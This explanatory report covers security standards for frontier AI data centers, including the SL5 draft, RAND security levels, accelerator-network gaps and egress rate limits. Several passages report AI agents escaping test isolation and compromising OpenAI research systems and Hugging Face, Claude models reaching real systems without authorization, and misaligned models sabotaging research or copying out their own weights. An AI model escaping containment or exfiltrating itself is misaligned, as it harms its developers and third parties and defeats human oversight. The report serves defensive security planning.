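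The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the group operates within the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators contributed to the draft. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but the authors note that inclusion does not mean endorsement. Contributing to the draft also does not mean that either company has adopted the standard.

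The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on June 4, 2026, is still version 0.1. It contains 43 controls in ten families. The task force acknowledges that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines.

The attacker in the draft is RAND's OC5, an operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over four years, the full budget would come to $250,000 per person per year, so much of it would probably go to salaries. The budget therefore understates the attacker's strength, since the operation can also use the state's existing infrastructure and access developed over decades.

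The draft aims to protect more than RAND's 2024 framework, which considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Thiergart and her coauthors add research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, data that an attacker could poison before it reaches a model, and outputs that could help someone imitate a model. They also aim to protect integrity and availability. "SL5" therefore means different things in the two documents, and a company could plausibly meet RAND's goal and still be open to sabotage.

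### Ideas that people can carry in their heads

The levels suit weights well because weights are large and a company can keep them in a few places. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI, are smaller and harder to confine. RAND's 2024 study left out model architecture partly because an engineer can remember it and many more people need to know it than need to read the weights.

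RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the earlier framework to this problem. It lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and proposes five insight security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Limiting how much data can leave a network does little to protect an idea that fits in one sentence, so a company could have SL5 protection for its weights and much weaker protection for its research.

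A thief who steals only an algorithmic insight still needs chips, data and skilled staff to train a model with it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. Protecting weights is therefore more urgent against most thieves. The difference is smaller for a state that already has its own AI companies, where one good idea could improve many models. RAND describes what each security level would probably require but does not say which level a company should choose.

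### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards, when the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

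OpenAI concluded that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. RAND's scale would be an awkward basis for those standards because these agents do not fit it well. They had no budget or state backing, but they started inside the company. Background checks and the threat of prison help against human insiders but have no obvious equivalent for these agents. The agents also compromised research infrastructure and another company's systems, which a framework that covers only the theft of weights would not address.

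Thiergart and her coauthors describe misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to this threat, and the SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model*, part of the June web edition, takes the same position. The authors argue that defenses against states overlap substantially with defenses against misaligned models, and they expect later versions to address these models more directly.

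The July incident partly supports them. A network with no outside connections would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but would not by itself have protected the research infrastructure inside the company. The draft would confine experiments run by AI models to separate environments, away from the weights. That should help, although OpenAI had also put its agents in an environment it expected to contain them.

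### A breach of a messaging system

An intruder can also get valuable information from a company's office systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 case in which someone reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained confidential details of its technology.

RAND's security levels apply to individual systems, so one company can have systems at different levels. A breach of a messaging system therefore doesn't prove that the machines holding the weights don't meet SL3. The breach could still help someone who wanted the weights, because internal messages might reveal an algorithmic insight or the name of someone with access.

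### Whether SL5 could stop a state

Critics of the top security level argue that even RAND's full list of measures would not stop a determined state, and that no company would adopt them all. RAND's own experts disagreed about the first point. Some thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker. Little public evidence exists to settle the disagreement, because successful state operations usually stay secret.

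The RAND benchmark requires a "completely isolated network" but also asks for strict limits on that network's external connections, which implies that some are allowed. If a company can approve a few connections, commercial pressure may lead it to approve more. The SL5 draft allows no external network connections. New data still has to enter the network, however, and the draft acknowledges that the best available screening would not reliably catch hostile content from a sophisticated attacker. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

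Given these weaknesses, SL5 seems unlikely to stop every operation of this kind, and even RAND's definition does not require it to. The measures could still be worth having, because they would make theft slower and more expensive and would probably stop many lesser operations by the same states.

The objection about adoption is also serious. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The task force itself expects SL5 to require "unprecedented coordination" to keep companies productive and the country competitive.

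The task force replies that companies do not have to adopt SL5 now. It wants them to keep the option of activating SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. In 2024, RAND similarly advised organizations that needed to climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures while still working on the lower levels.

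This is a good answer to a company that fears losing research speed today, but the company would have to pay for construction and special hardware that it might never use at full strength. It would also have to activate SL5 early enough, because activation does not recover weights that someone has already copied, and a spy may already be on the staff. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The task force thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before any company reaches SL5.

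## Where conventional controls fail to fit AI clusters

RAND and the SL5 Task Force plan for attackers far stronger than most audits consider. That alone does not show that AI data centers need standards of their own, because a company could apply the strictest existing ones. The argument for separate standards has four premises:

1. Model weights are compact and easy to copy, so a single theft is enough.
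2. The likely attackers include states.
3. Standard controls presuppose points where someone can inspect traffic, and the networks between accelerators lack them.
4. If each company adapts existing baselines for itself, outsiders have no common basis for judging the results.

In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation looked for places where existing standards' assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility do not hold for AI training. The standards included the CSF, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The analysis covered only single-owner, single-user sites that train frontier models, which excludes rented clusters and inference. Draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers both.

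The foundation's main finding was that the common standards were not designed for AI training. It identified gaps in six areas: internal traffic, the management plane, hardware and its suppliers, checkpoints, detection and response, and physical security.

### Valuable files and state attackers

AI models are valuable and easy to copy, which justifies strict rules on copying more than it justifies a new standard. IAPS estimates the investment behind a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry a two-terabyte model in under three minutes. Drug companies and chip designers also keep very valuable files that are easy to copy, and they manage with general standards.

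Model weights are so large that they are hard to move unnoticed. An AI standard can use this by capping how much data leaves a network. A general baseline can't set such a cap, because it also has to suit systems that normally send out large amounts of data.

The premise that states will target AI companies is hard to dispute. IAPS names China and Russia as likely attackers and notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed hidden in critical US networks for months or years. However, CNSSI 1253 is already written for attackers of this kind, so the premise mainly shows that AI companies should use stricter rules than they do now. Those rules may not be enough either, since foreign states frequently breach high-security government systems.

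IAPS also argues that an AI company will probably spend too little on preventing a breach, because part of the harm falls on national security and on other companies. This would be a reason for outside pressure even if the existing controls fitted AI clusters perfectly.

### Traffic that bypasses the operating system

SC-7, the main SP 800-53 control on network boundaries, requires organizations to monitor and control communications at external interfaces and at "key internal managed interfaces," according to the text reproduced in FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*. NIST's examples of managed interfaces, listed in myctrl.tools' *SC-7 Boundary Protection*, include gateways, routers and firewalls. The control therefore covers some internal traffic, but it depends on a device in the path that can inspect traffic and block some of it.

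Much of the monitoring in an ordinary data center happens in the operating system. A program hands its data to the operating system, which splits it into packets for the network card. On the receiving machine, the operating system applies firewall rules, can log the connection, and passes the data to another program.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) removes these steps. A program registers a region of memory with its network card and gives the other machine an address and a key. The other machine's card can then request a read or write of that region, which the local card performs without involving the operating system. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 0.74 microseconds for RDMA and 8.95 for an ordinary connection between the same two servers. A training run exchanges data constantly, so its operators have a strong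 reason to accept the loss of monitoring.

*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst et al., 2025) notes that RDMA bypasses the operating system and, with it, all of the system's security features. The paper cites earlier work showing that an attacker can easily hijack an existing RDMA connection despite the keys. RDMA also has no encryption of its own. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), operators can't add TLS, the usual kind, because it depends on software that RDMA skips. Many newer network cards encrypt the traffic in hardware instead.

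Traffic volume causes a separate problem. Security teams usually divide a network into segments and inspect the traffic between them, which works well when the segments rarely communicate. In a training run, accelerators throughout the cluster have to pool their gradients at every step. A firewall between segments would have to inspect all of this traffic without delaying it, because a delay anywhere holds up the whole job.

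It seems possible to build inspection and enforcement points into the networks that join accelerators, though the Foundation for American Innovation concludes that they "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics." Heer and colleagues built a programmable network card that encrypted RDMA traffic at 100 gigabits per second and added only 25 nanoseconds of delay. The same design could run a small machine-learning model that looked for malicious programs in the traffic without slowing the network. The model caught about 98% of programs that filled whole packets and 89% of those embedded in larger messages.

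These results do not directly apply to weight theft. The detector was trained to distinguish malware from ordinary files such as images and spreadsheets, but stolen weights look the same as weights that belong on the network. Links between accelerators in a rack are also many times faster than 100 gigabits per second. Bångsbo and colleagues ran encryption on a network switch and reached at most 1.9 gigabits per second, compared with 37.2 without encryption on the same equipment. The switch had no encryption hardware, so each packet passed through its circuits ten times for every 16 bytes of data.

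*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes Bedrock, a system in which the switch forwards RDMA packets only between machines that have registered a connection. This check takes much less work than reading the packets' contents, so it is probably a more realistic control for a training cluster. It would not stop a registered machine from misusing its access.

Encryption would not stop that either. It protects against someone who taps a cable, but it also hides the traffic from the operator's own monitoring devices. Encryption of the direct links between accelerators is fairly new. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes these links as unprotected on Nvidia's H100 chips and encrypted on their successors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the resulting loss of bandwidth at about 10 to 18%.

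### Management controllers and firmware

Baseboard management controllers have serious weaknesses. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security researchers found in one widely used firmware package, and nine working exploits they wrote. After compromising a controller, they got into the host's operating system without a user's password. The firmware's vendor worked with them on fixes, but companies' normal security monitoring often doesn't cover controllers like these.

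Many operators also leave the controllers exposed. The security company Lava found 36,872 that were reachable from the internet (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). Nearly 25,000 of them gave out data before login that could help an attacker work out the password. Lava found ransom notes on some, so criminals are already using this route. The count combines business, cloud and AI sites, so it does not show how well the leading AI companies protect their own controllers.

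Lava recommends ordinary remedies, such as taking the controllers off the internet, putting them on a separate network and replacing factory passwords. Nvidia's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for AI clouds, already specifies a dedicated, restricted network that administrators can enter only through a hardened server. Clearly worded requirements can therefore mostly close the gap in management-plane security, if someone checks for compliance. The management plane deserves more attention in an AI cluster because a compromise there can spread across the whole cluster, as the Foundation for American Innovation warns.

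Firmware runs below the operating system, in management controllers, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on it among the most significant threats to an AI data center, because malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A security team that rebuilds a host after an intrusion may therefore leave the intruder in place. AI clusters add many devices whose firmware the operator has to trust. These devices come from few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand better security.

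### Altered checkpoints and faulty chips

SP 800-53 already requires organizations to protect the confidentiality and integrity of their backups, and a checkpoint is a kind of backup. But training jobs write checkpoints automatically, and engineers may think of them as temporary files. A company could therefore guard the finished model closely while keeping near-complete copies in less secure storage. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to define checkpoints as critical data and treat the systems that store them as highly privileged, which companies could do with current technology.

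A saboteur can also alter the latest checkpoint and wait for the next hardware failure, after which the run will resume from the altered copy. If the software signs each checkpoint when writing it, it can detect later changes before restarting. A signature does not help if the model was already wrong when the software signed it.

A model can be corrupted without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a processor or accelerator produces an incorrect result without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. Because accelerators pool their gradients, one chip's error can affect the whole model and then enter the signed checkpoint. Google guards against this with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy.

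A conventional security standard might leave such measures to the reliability engineers. In a training cluster they also matter for security, because an investigator who can't rule out a faulty chip will struggle to prove sabotage. Attackers can also deliberately cause errors like those from a faulty chip. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which Rowhammer-style attacks, which disturb memory until stored bits change, worked on GPUs and substantially reduced a model's accuracy.

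### Noticing a theft and stopping a run

Hosts in a training cluster routinely load weights and write large checkpoints, so a very large transfer inside the cluster isn't suspicious in itself. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from business computing may be infeasible at this volume of data. Operators can still record who starts jobs, who opens checkpoint files and what leaves the site. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring access patterns in this way, although they expect the clusters' size and speed to make real-time detection very difficult.

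Responding to an intrusion also disrupts more work in an AI cluster than in an office. Disconnecting a suspect office laptop interrupts one employee's work for an afternoon, but disconnecting a host in the middle of a training run can stop thousands of accelerators. If the security team thinks someone altered the model, it also has to decide which checkpoint to trust. An intruder who was present for a month could have altered any checkpoint from that month, so the only safe choice might be to discard that month's training.

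The foundation advises companies to prepare for long recoveries and to write procedures in advance for weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and manipulation of training data. It also found that the industry lacks a common vocabulary for such events, which matters when companies decide what to tell others. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of its 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. Shared definitions would leave less of that decision to a company's judgment, although they would not force it to report a breach.

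### Rented machines, public services and distant sites

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" that arises when a model's owner rents machines and serves outside users. The users want to keep their data private, and the owner wants to protect the model's weights and algorithms. The operator has to protect the site from malicious code, which is easier if it can see what its customers are running. Conventional audits mostly check the operator's procedures, so the users and the owner still have to trust the operator. Confidential computing would reduce the need for that trust by processing data in a hardware-isolated area that the operator can't read.

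Customers can also endanger one another. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. SP 800-53 already has a control against leaks through shared resources, so an overlay could specify that it applies to accelerator memory. A customer might also break out of its virtual machine and reach the host or another customer's data. Renting each machine to only one customer at a time avoids much of this risk, but makes it harder for the operator to fill idle capacity.

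Ordinary access control decides whether a user may make a particular request, which makes it weak against distillation attacks on public AI services. Each request in such an attack may be legitimate, and the harm comes from collecting enough answers to train a model that imitates the original. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and answers and using AI to screen prompts, but an attacker who spread the requests across many accounts could still look like a group of ordinary customers.

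Limits on power and cooling also lead companies to train one model at several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train together almost in real time. Traffic that would normally stay inside one building then travels long distances, where an attacker can try to intercept it. Existing standards already call for encryption on such links, but Thiergart and colleagues consider it an open question whether even several encryption devices in series would be enough against a state. If not, companies might have to carry large transfers on physical drives, which could make multi-site training impractical.

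### Whether adapted baselines give a common measure

Two companies could adapt NIST's high baseline to their training clusters in very different ways and both satisfy their assessors. One might treat the whole accelerator network as a single trusted zone and inspect nothing inside it, while the other encrypts the traffic and restricts which machines can connect. A customer who heard only that they followed the high baseline could not tell them apart.

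A certificate may not show customers which protections a cluster lacks. Lambda (2025), a company that rents out AI clusters, lists a SOC 2 Type II assessment in its data sheet, where it also discloses that storage traffic inside a cluster is not encrypted by default. Customers can add their own encryption, but they would not learn about this default from the certificate alone.

Separate adaptations therefore give no common basis for assurance, but this does not mean the industry needs an entirely new set of controls. The Foundation for American Innovation states that existing standards are not "wrong or insufficient" for the environments they were designed for, and that many of their controls remain foundational. It recommends shared overlays that start from a proven set of controls, such as the high baseline, rather than an entirely new set. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial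 Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends that operators implement existing research and standards.

Some evidence suggests that overlays can resolve much of the mismatch between conventional controls and AI clusters. In May, NIST (2026) finalized its overlay for supercomputers, which also use fast internal networks and accelerators. It adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares SP 800-53 with 243 requirements that the Cloud Security Alliance wrote for AI. It estimates that SP 800-53 covers 74.4% of each requirement on average and rates only two as weakly covered.

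Neither example proves that existing controls would protect a frontier model. NIST built the supercomputer overlay on its moderate baseline, which does not address insiders or advanced persistent threats. The coverage figure depends on the mappers' judgment. It also compares documents, so a control can count as covered even if no product can implement it in an accelerator network. In a report described in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, Lava Labs considers the risks of ordinary and AI data centers largely similar, but finds that AI changes how easily attackers can exploit them and how far the damage spreads.

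Overlays provide a common measure only if companies use the same one, and the current drafts have different starting points. An outline from NIST (2026) for organizations that use predictive AI assumes the moderate baseline, the foundation prefers the high baseline, and the SL5 team plans to work from Impact Level 6. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST's planned AI overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, agents and the practices of AI developers, and none is specifically about the cluster.

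The SL5 draft has 43 controls, while myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 in the high baseline. Because the draft is only a partial overlay, its number of controls is not a good guide to how much new material an AI standard needs.

### Which gaps new wording can close

Better-worded controls could bring current practice much closer to that of a well-run AI cluster. The controls that need new technology are mostly those that matter for defending against a state or a skilled insider.

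| Gap | What a reworded control could require now | What still needs better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Limits on which machines may connect; encryption where the hardware supports it | Inspecting contents at full speed |
| Management plane | A separate network, one guarded entrance and new passwords | Little, apart from safer firmware |
| Hardware and firmware | Vetting of suppliers and signed updates | Accelerators that protect a model even when the host is compromised |
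| Checkpoints | Strict access rules, approval of copies and signatures | Finding sabotage that happened before the signature |
| Silent data corruption | Hardware screening and repeated calculations | Catching rare errors without slowing training much |
| Detection and response | Shared definitions, prepared procedures and access logs | Real-time monitoring of the accelerator network |
| Physical security | Rules that governments already use for classified sites | AI chips that leak less through their emissions |
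| Shared accelerators | Clearing memory between customers or renting whole machines | Dependable protection from the operator and other customers |
| Distillation | Logs and limits on requests | Telling a patient attacker from ordinary customers |
| Training at several sites | Encrypted links, or training at one site | Confidence that a long-distance link can resist a state |

Some requirements are difficult to sort because only newer equipment can meet them. Nvidia's requirements for AI clouds include encryption and mutual authentication of all east-west traffic. If that includes the direct links between accelerators, a site with H100 chips could comply only by sending the traffic through the hosts, which would lose much of the links' speed. A site with the next generation of chips could encrypt the links and lose less bandwidth. An AI standard would therefore have to specify which generations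 of hardware each requirement covers, or assessors would have to grant exceptions to many clusters already in use.

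## Network isolation and limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights only if the operator knows every route by which data can leave, so the SL5 draft combines the limit with an isolated network. But "isolated" can mean several things, and companies that use the word may have very different levels of protection.

### Air gaps, diodes and gateways

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. A remote attacker has no path to it, and data enters or leaves only when somebody carries it, usually on a drive. The protection depends on who can bring drives in and out.

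A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fiber has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no software change can reverse the flow. An inward-pointing diode lets a company bring in training data without opening a route for weights to leave. An outward-pointing one might send logs to a security team elsewhere. Outsiders can't send commands through it, but an intruder already inside could use it to send weights out. Diodes are awkward for interactive work because a researcher who sent a command through one would need another route for the answer.

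A filtered gateway inspects data passing in either direction and blocks whatever breaks the rules. Governments use strict versions, called guards, between networks that hold information of different sensitivity. According to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, ordinary commercial products generally lack the capabilities of the most trusted guards. Any filter also has to recognize what it should block, which a thief can make harder by encrypting or disguising a file.

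A rate-limited gateway restricts how much data can pass each second, whatever the data contains. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centers can limit the rate of both incoming and outgoing traffic, but they suggest no figures. One gateway can both filter traffic and limit its rate.

Isolation that depends on software settings can fail if those settings are wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models, which were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. An air-gapped environment would have had no connection to misconfigure. A customer or assessor should therefore ask whether a system is physically disconnected from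 outside networks or isolated only by software settings such as firewall rules.

### The SL5 Network

Thiergart and colleagues describe the proposed SL5 Network as air-gapped, but only in the sense that it connects to no other network. It may include several data centers and remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links that run outside the buildings. An attacker who tapped one of these links would see encrypted traffic, whereas a true air gap would leave no link to tap.

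The Weight Enclaves within this network contain the machines that can read a covered model's weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and research on its internal workings all happen there. The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks," but people elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send them code and requests and receive answers. In practice, the boundary of an enclave is a rate-limited gateway with some monitoring.

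For example, a researcher in the San Francisco office might send a question to a covered model. Devices at the office encrypt her question, which crosses the long-distance link and is decrypted at the data center. It then enters the enclave, where the weights stay throughout, and the model writes an answer. The answer passes through the enclave's limit on outgoing data and returns to her by the same encrypted route.

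Two layers let a company apply its strictest rules, including those on running code, to fewer machines. Less sensitive models can run in the outer network, and so can experiments that AI models carry out in confined environments. An intruder who took over a machine in the outer network could probably steal research from it, but would still have to get into an enclave to reach the weights.

Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves at different sites, but may not connect them directly by network. If a transfer is too large for an enclave's limit, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs a separate building, a separate room or only a separate rack. The choice may matter little for a large training cluster, which could fill a building anyway, but it would matter more to a company that wanted to run a covered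 model on a few machines in a shared hall.

### Two encryptors in series

The draft requires at least two inline network encryptors at every connection between facilities. These devices encrypt all traffic before it leaves a site. Traffic passes through them in turn, and each adds a layer of encryption. Matching devices at the receiving site remove the layers in reverse order.

The two devices must come from different manufacturers, a practice based on the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two." If one manufacturer's firmware has a flaw, or a spy has tampered with its products, the other layer should still protect the traffic. This protection is weaker if both manufacturers use the same chip or cryptographic software. The draft defines different suppliers only as different companies, so a careful buyer would need to compare the devices' chips and software. NIST also warns that mixing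 technologies adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

The cryptographic parts must be validated at Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard whose third level includes protection against physical tampering. The government and its contractors can get devices certified to a higher standard, NSA Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues say these devices may be preferable if the government cooperates, and they leave open whether Level 3 is enough against a state. They also have not settled how to provide backups for encryptors that fail closed, meaning that they stop all traffic when they break. Failing closed protects secrecy, but one fault can cut off a site.

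The draft also requires traffic from the enclaves to pass through a protected distribution system, which is a hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering. Government rules for intelligence facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic as well. The overview describes the conduit as a measure for nearby connections, and one would be hard to build across a continent, but the control covers all enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area. Read literally, this might include the answer sent to the researcher in San Francisco, so a later version needs to define enclave traffic more clearly.

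### How long a theft would take

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A limit on outgoing data therefore caps how much an attacker can steal and how much of itself a misaligned model can copy out.

A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. Copying it out at one megabyte (10<sup>6</sup> bytes) per second would take about 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it would take about 3.2 years.

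The thief can halve the file size, and therefore the transfer time, by storing the weights at four bits each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka suggesting that a thief could probably compress weights to about one bit each, if they could retrain the model afterward to repair the damage. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that the thief uses the entire permitted rate.

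| Bits per weight | Size of a trillion-weight model | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 100 kB/s | Time at 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 5.8 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 0.125 terabytes | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |

Thiergart and colleagues write that a hardware limit prevents the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected." That is true if the theft would take longer than the model stays valuable. At 10 kilobytes per second, a thief would need 3.2 years to copy the whole model, which would probably be obsolete by then, but a heavily compressed copy could leave in under five months. At one megabyte per second, the whole model could leave in less than two weeks, so the company would still depend on catching the theft in time.

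The draft doesn't set a maximum rate for outgoing data. It tells companies to choose one low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales," given the size of the model and the attackers they expect. Its appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. An assessor could easily test whether a gateway kept to its limit by trying to send data faster, but judging whether the limit was low enough would be harder without agreement on the minimum time a theft should take.

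The limit on outgoing data has to be in hardware because a thief with an administrator's account could change a software setting. The draft does not prescribe a particular device, but a serial cable is one example of how a hardware limit might work. At a common setting of 115,200 bits per second, it carries at most about 11.5 kilobytes per second.

### Exits that the cap does not cover

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) stresses that rate limits are effective only if they cover every outgoing connection from every place where the weights are stored. A forgotten backup server with an ordinary internet connection could give the weights a faster route out than the rate-limited gateway and undo the protection of the whole enclave.

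Running the same model in several enclaves also weakens the limit. If each of four enclaves may send 10 kilobytes per second, an intruder who controlled all four could take a different quarter of the model from each, reducing the time needed to steal it from 3.2 years to about 290 days. A company with copies at several sites should therefore set one limit on their combined outgoing data.

Encrypted drives are meant to bypass the limit on outgoing data. A drive that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes, so its protection depends on the encryption, the courier and the people who approve the copy. Someone who stole the drive would need only its encryption key to read the data, and the limit would do little to stop that key from leaking. A typical key is 32 bytes long and would pass through a 10-kilobyte-per-second gateway in about three thousandths of a second. The company therefore has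 to keep its keys in protected hardware and have two people approve their use, as the draft requires.

### Are the outputs small enough?

The draft explicitly bases the limit on the assumption that covered models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they are not, a company must find other controls.

The assumption holds easily for a few researchers asking questions. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second allows 864 megabytes a day, which is more than 200 million tokens of text at roughly four bytes per token. But the company the draft describes would use its models much more heavily. If 1,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens per second, they would produce about 200 kilobytes per second. A limit high enough to allow that output would also let a thief take the one-terabyte model in 58 days.

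Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send out less data. A company can place systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from answers, or combine many results into one summary. A covered model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. These measures should save a lot of capacity, though a researcher who receives only summaries may find it harder to see why an experiment failed.

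Compression also favors the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses very well, while weights are generally harder to compress. For example, if the 1,000 copies' text shrank to a tenth of its size, the company could lower its limit to 20 kilobytes per second, and stealing the one-terabyte file would take 1.6 years. A thief could also compress the weights, with some loss of quality, so the advantage might be smaller in practice.

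The same paper proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable ones would exchange only short, size-limited questions and answers with a weaker gateway model, which would write the full text. This arrangement might also suit public services, where the volume of answers is much greater.

### Training at several sites

The assumption that outputs are small fails when one training run is spread over several sites. In ordinary training, the sites would have to combine their gradients at every step. With two bytes for each of a trillion weights, one exchange comes to 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, twice the size of the one-terabyte model. Sending that much data at one megabyte per second would take 23 days, and a long run needs many thousands of steps.

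No choice of rate solves this problem, because a link that is fast enough for the gradients is also fast enough for the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares this with using bandwidth limits to stop groups of chips from training together. A limit that made each gradient transfer take 10 hours might be enough for that purpose, but a limit that let a thief take the weights in 10 hours would clearly be inadequate. In the example above, a 10-hour exchange would require about 56 megabytes per second. Ordinary multi-site training therefore becomes impractical long before the limit is strict enough to protect the weights. Compressing the gradients would help, but a thief could also compress the weights.

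Version 0.1 of the draft would require exchanges of this size to travel on encrypted drives. Drives can carry enough data, since a courier who delivered two terabytes every day would match a connection running at about 23 megabytes per second. But the delay would be a problem, because the sites could combine their work only once a day instead of at every step. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, with the sites exchanging gradients daily.

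The draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be secured against a state. As a precaution, version 0.1 requires drives for large transfers between enclaves. The task force might relax this rule if experts showed that such links could be secure. Even then, a fast link would remove a layer of protection, because no limit on volume would remain to slow the theft if an attacker broke the encryption.

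Until somebody answers the question, a company that follows the draft has to fit each ordinary training run into one facility, whose power and cooling would limit the size of the run. A competitor that connected its sites with fast fiber would not have this limit, so the rule could put a company at a greater disadvantage than almost any other rule in the draft.

### Comparison with data-loss prevention

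Businesses usually rely on data-loss prevention software to stop information from leaving. It searches outgoing messages and files for signs of protected material, such as credit card numbers, a "confidential" label or a match with a known document, then blocks the transfer or alerts the security team. NIST's control on exfiltration, SC-7(10), lists these tools alongside other methods, many of which look for suspicious behavior, such as unusual traffic volumes or the regular signals that malware sends to whoever controls it.

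These methods suit an office, where a stolen customer list may be only a few megabytes and would pass through almost any rate limit within minutes. They work less well for model weights, because a thief can encrypt the file so that it matches nothing, then send it in small pieces over several weeks. Detection is also harder inside the cluster because, as the Foundation for American Innovation found, it lacks inspection points. A limit on outgoing data avoids this problem, since the operator needs to enforce it only at the edge of the enclave and does not need to understand the traffic.

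The SL5 draft combines monitoring with a hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data. Companies must track how much of the permitted rate they use and look for data hidden in ordinary traffic. The hardware limit restricts how much data can be lost if monitoring fails, but only monitoring could reveal the theft of something small, such as a description of a new training method.

### What Anthropic has put in place

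Anthropic has deployed an early form of such limits. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. They are among more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, the company's own standard for protecting more dangerous models. The accompanying report described most of the main additions as established practice elsewhere but called the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

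The 2025 version still depended on detection. If unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft, security systems could block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the rates over time until it would be very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed. It gave no rates and did not mention enforcement by hardware, so the measure was weaker than the fixed limit in the SL5 draft. To set any limit, however, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which immediately improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

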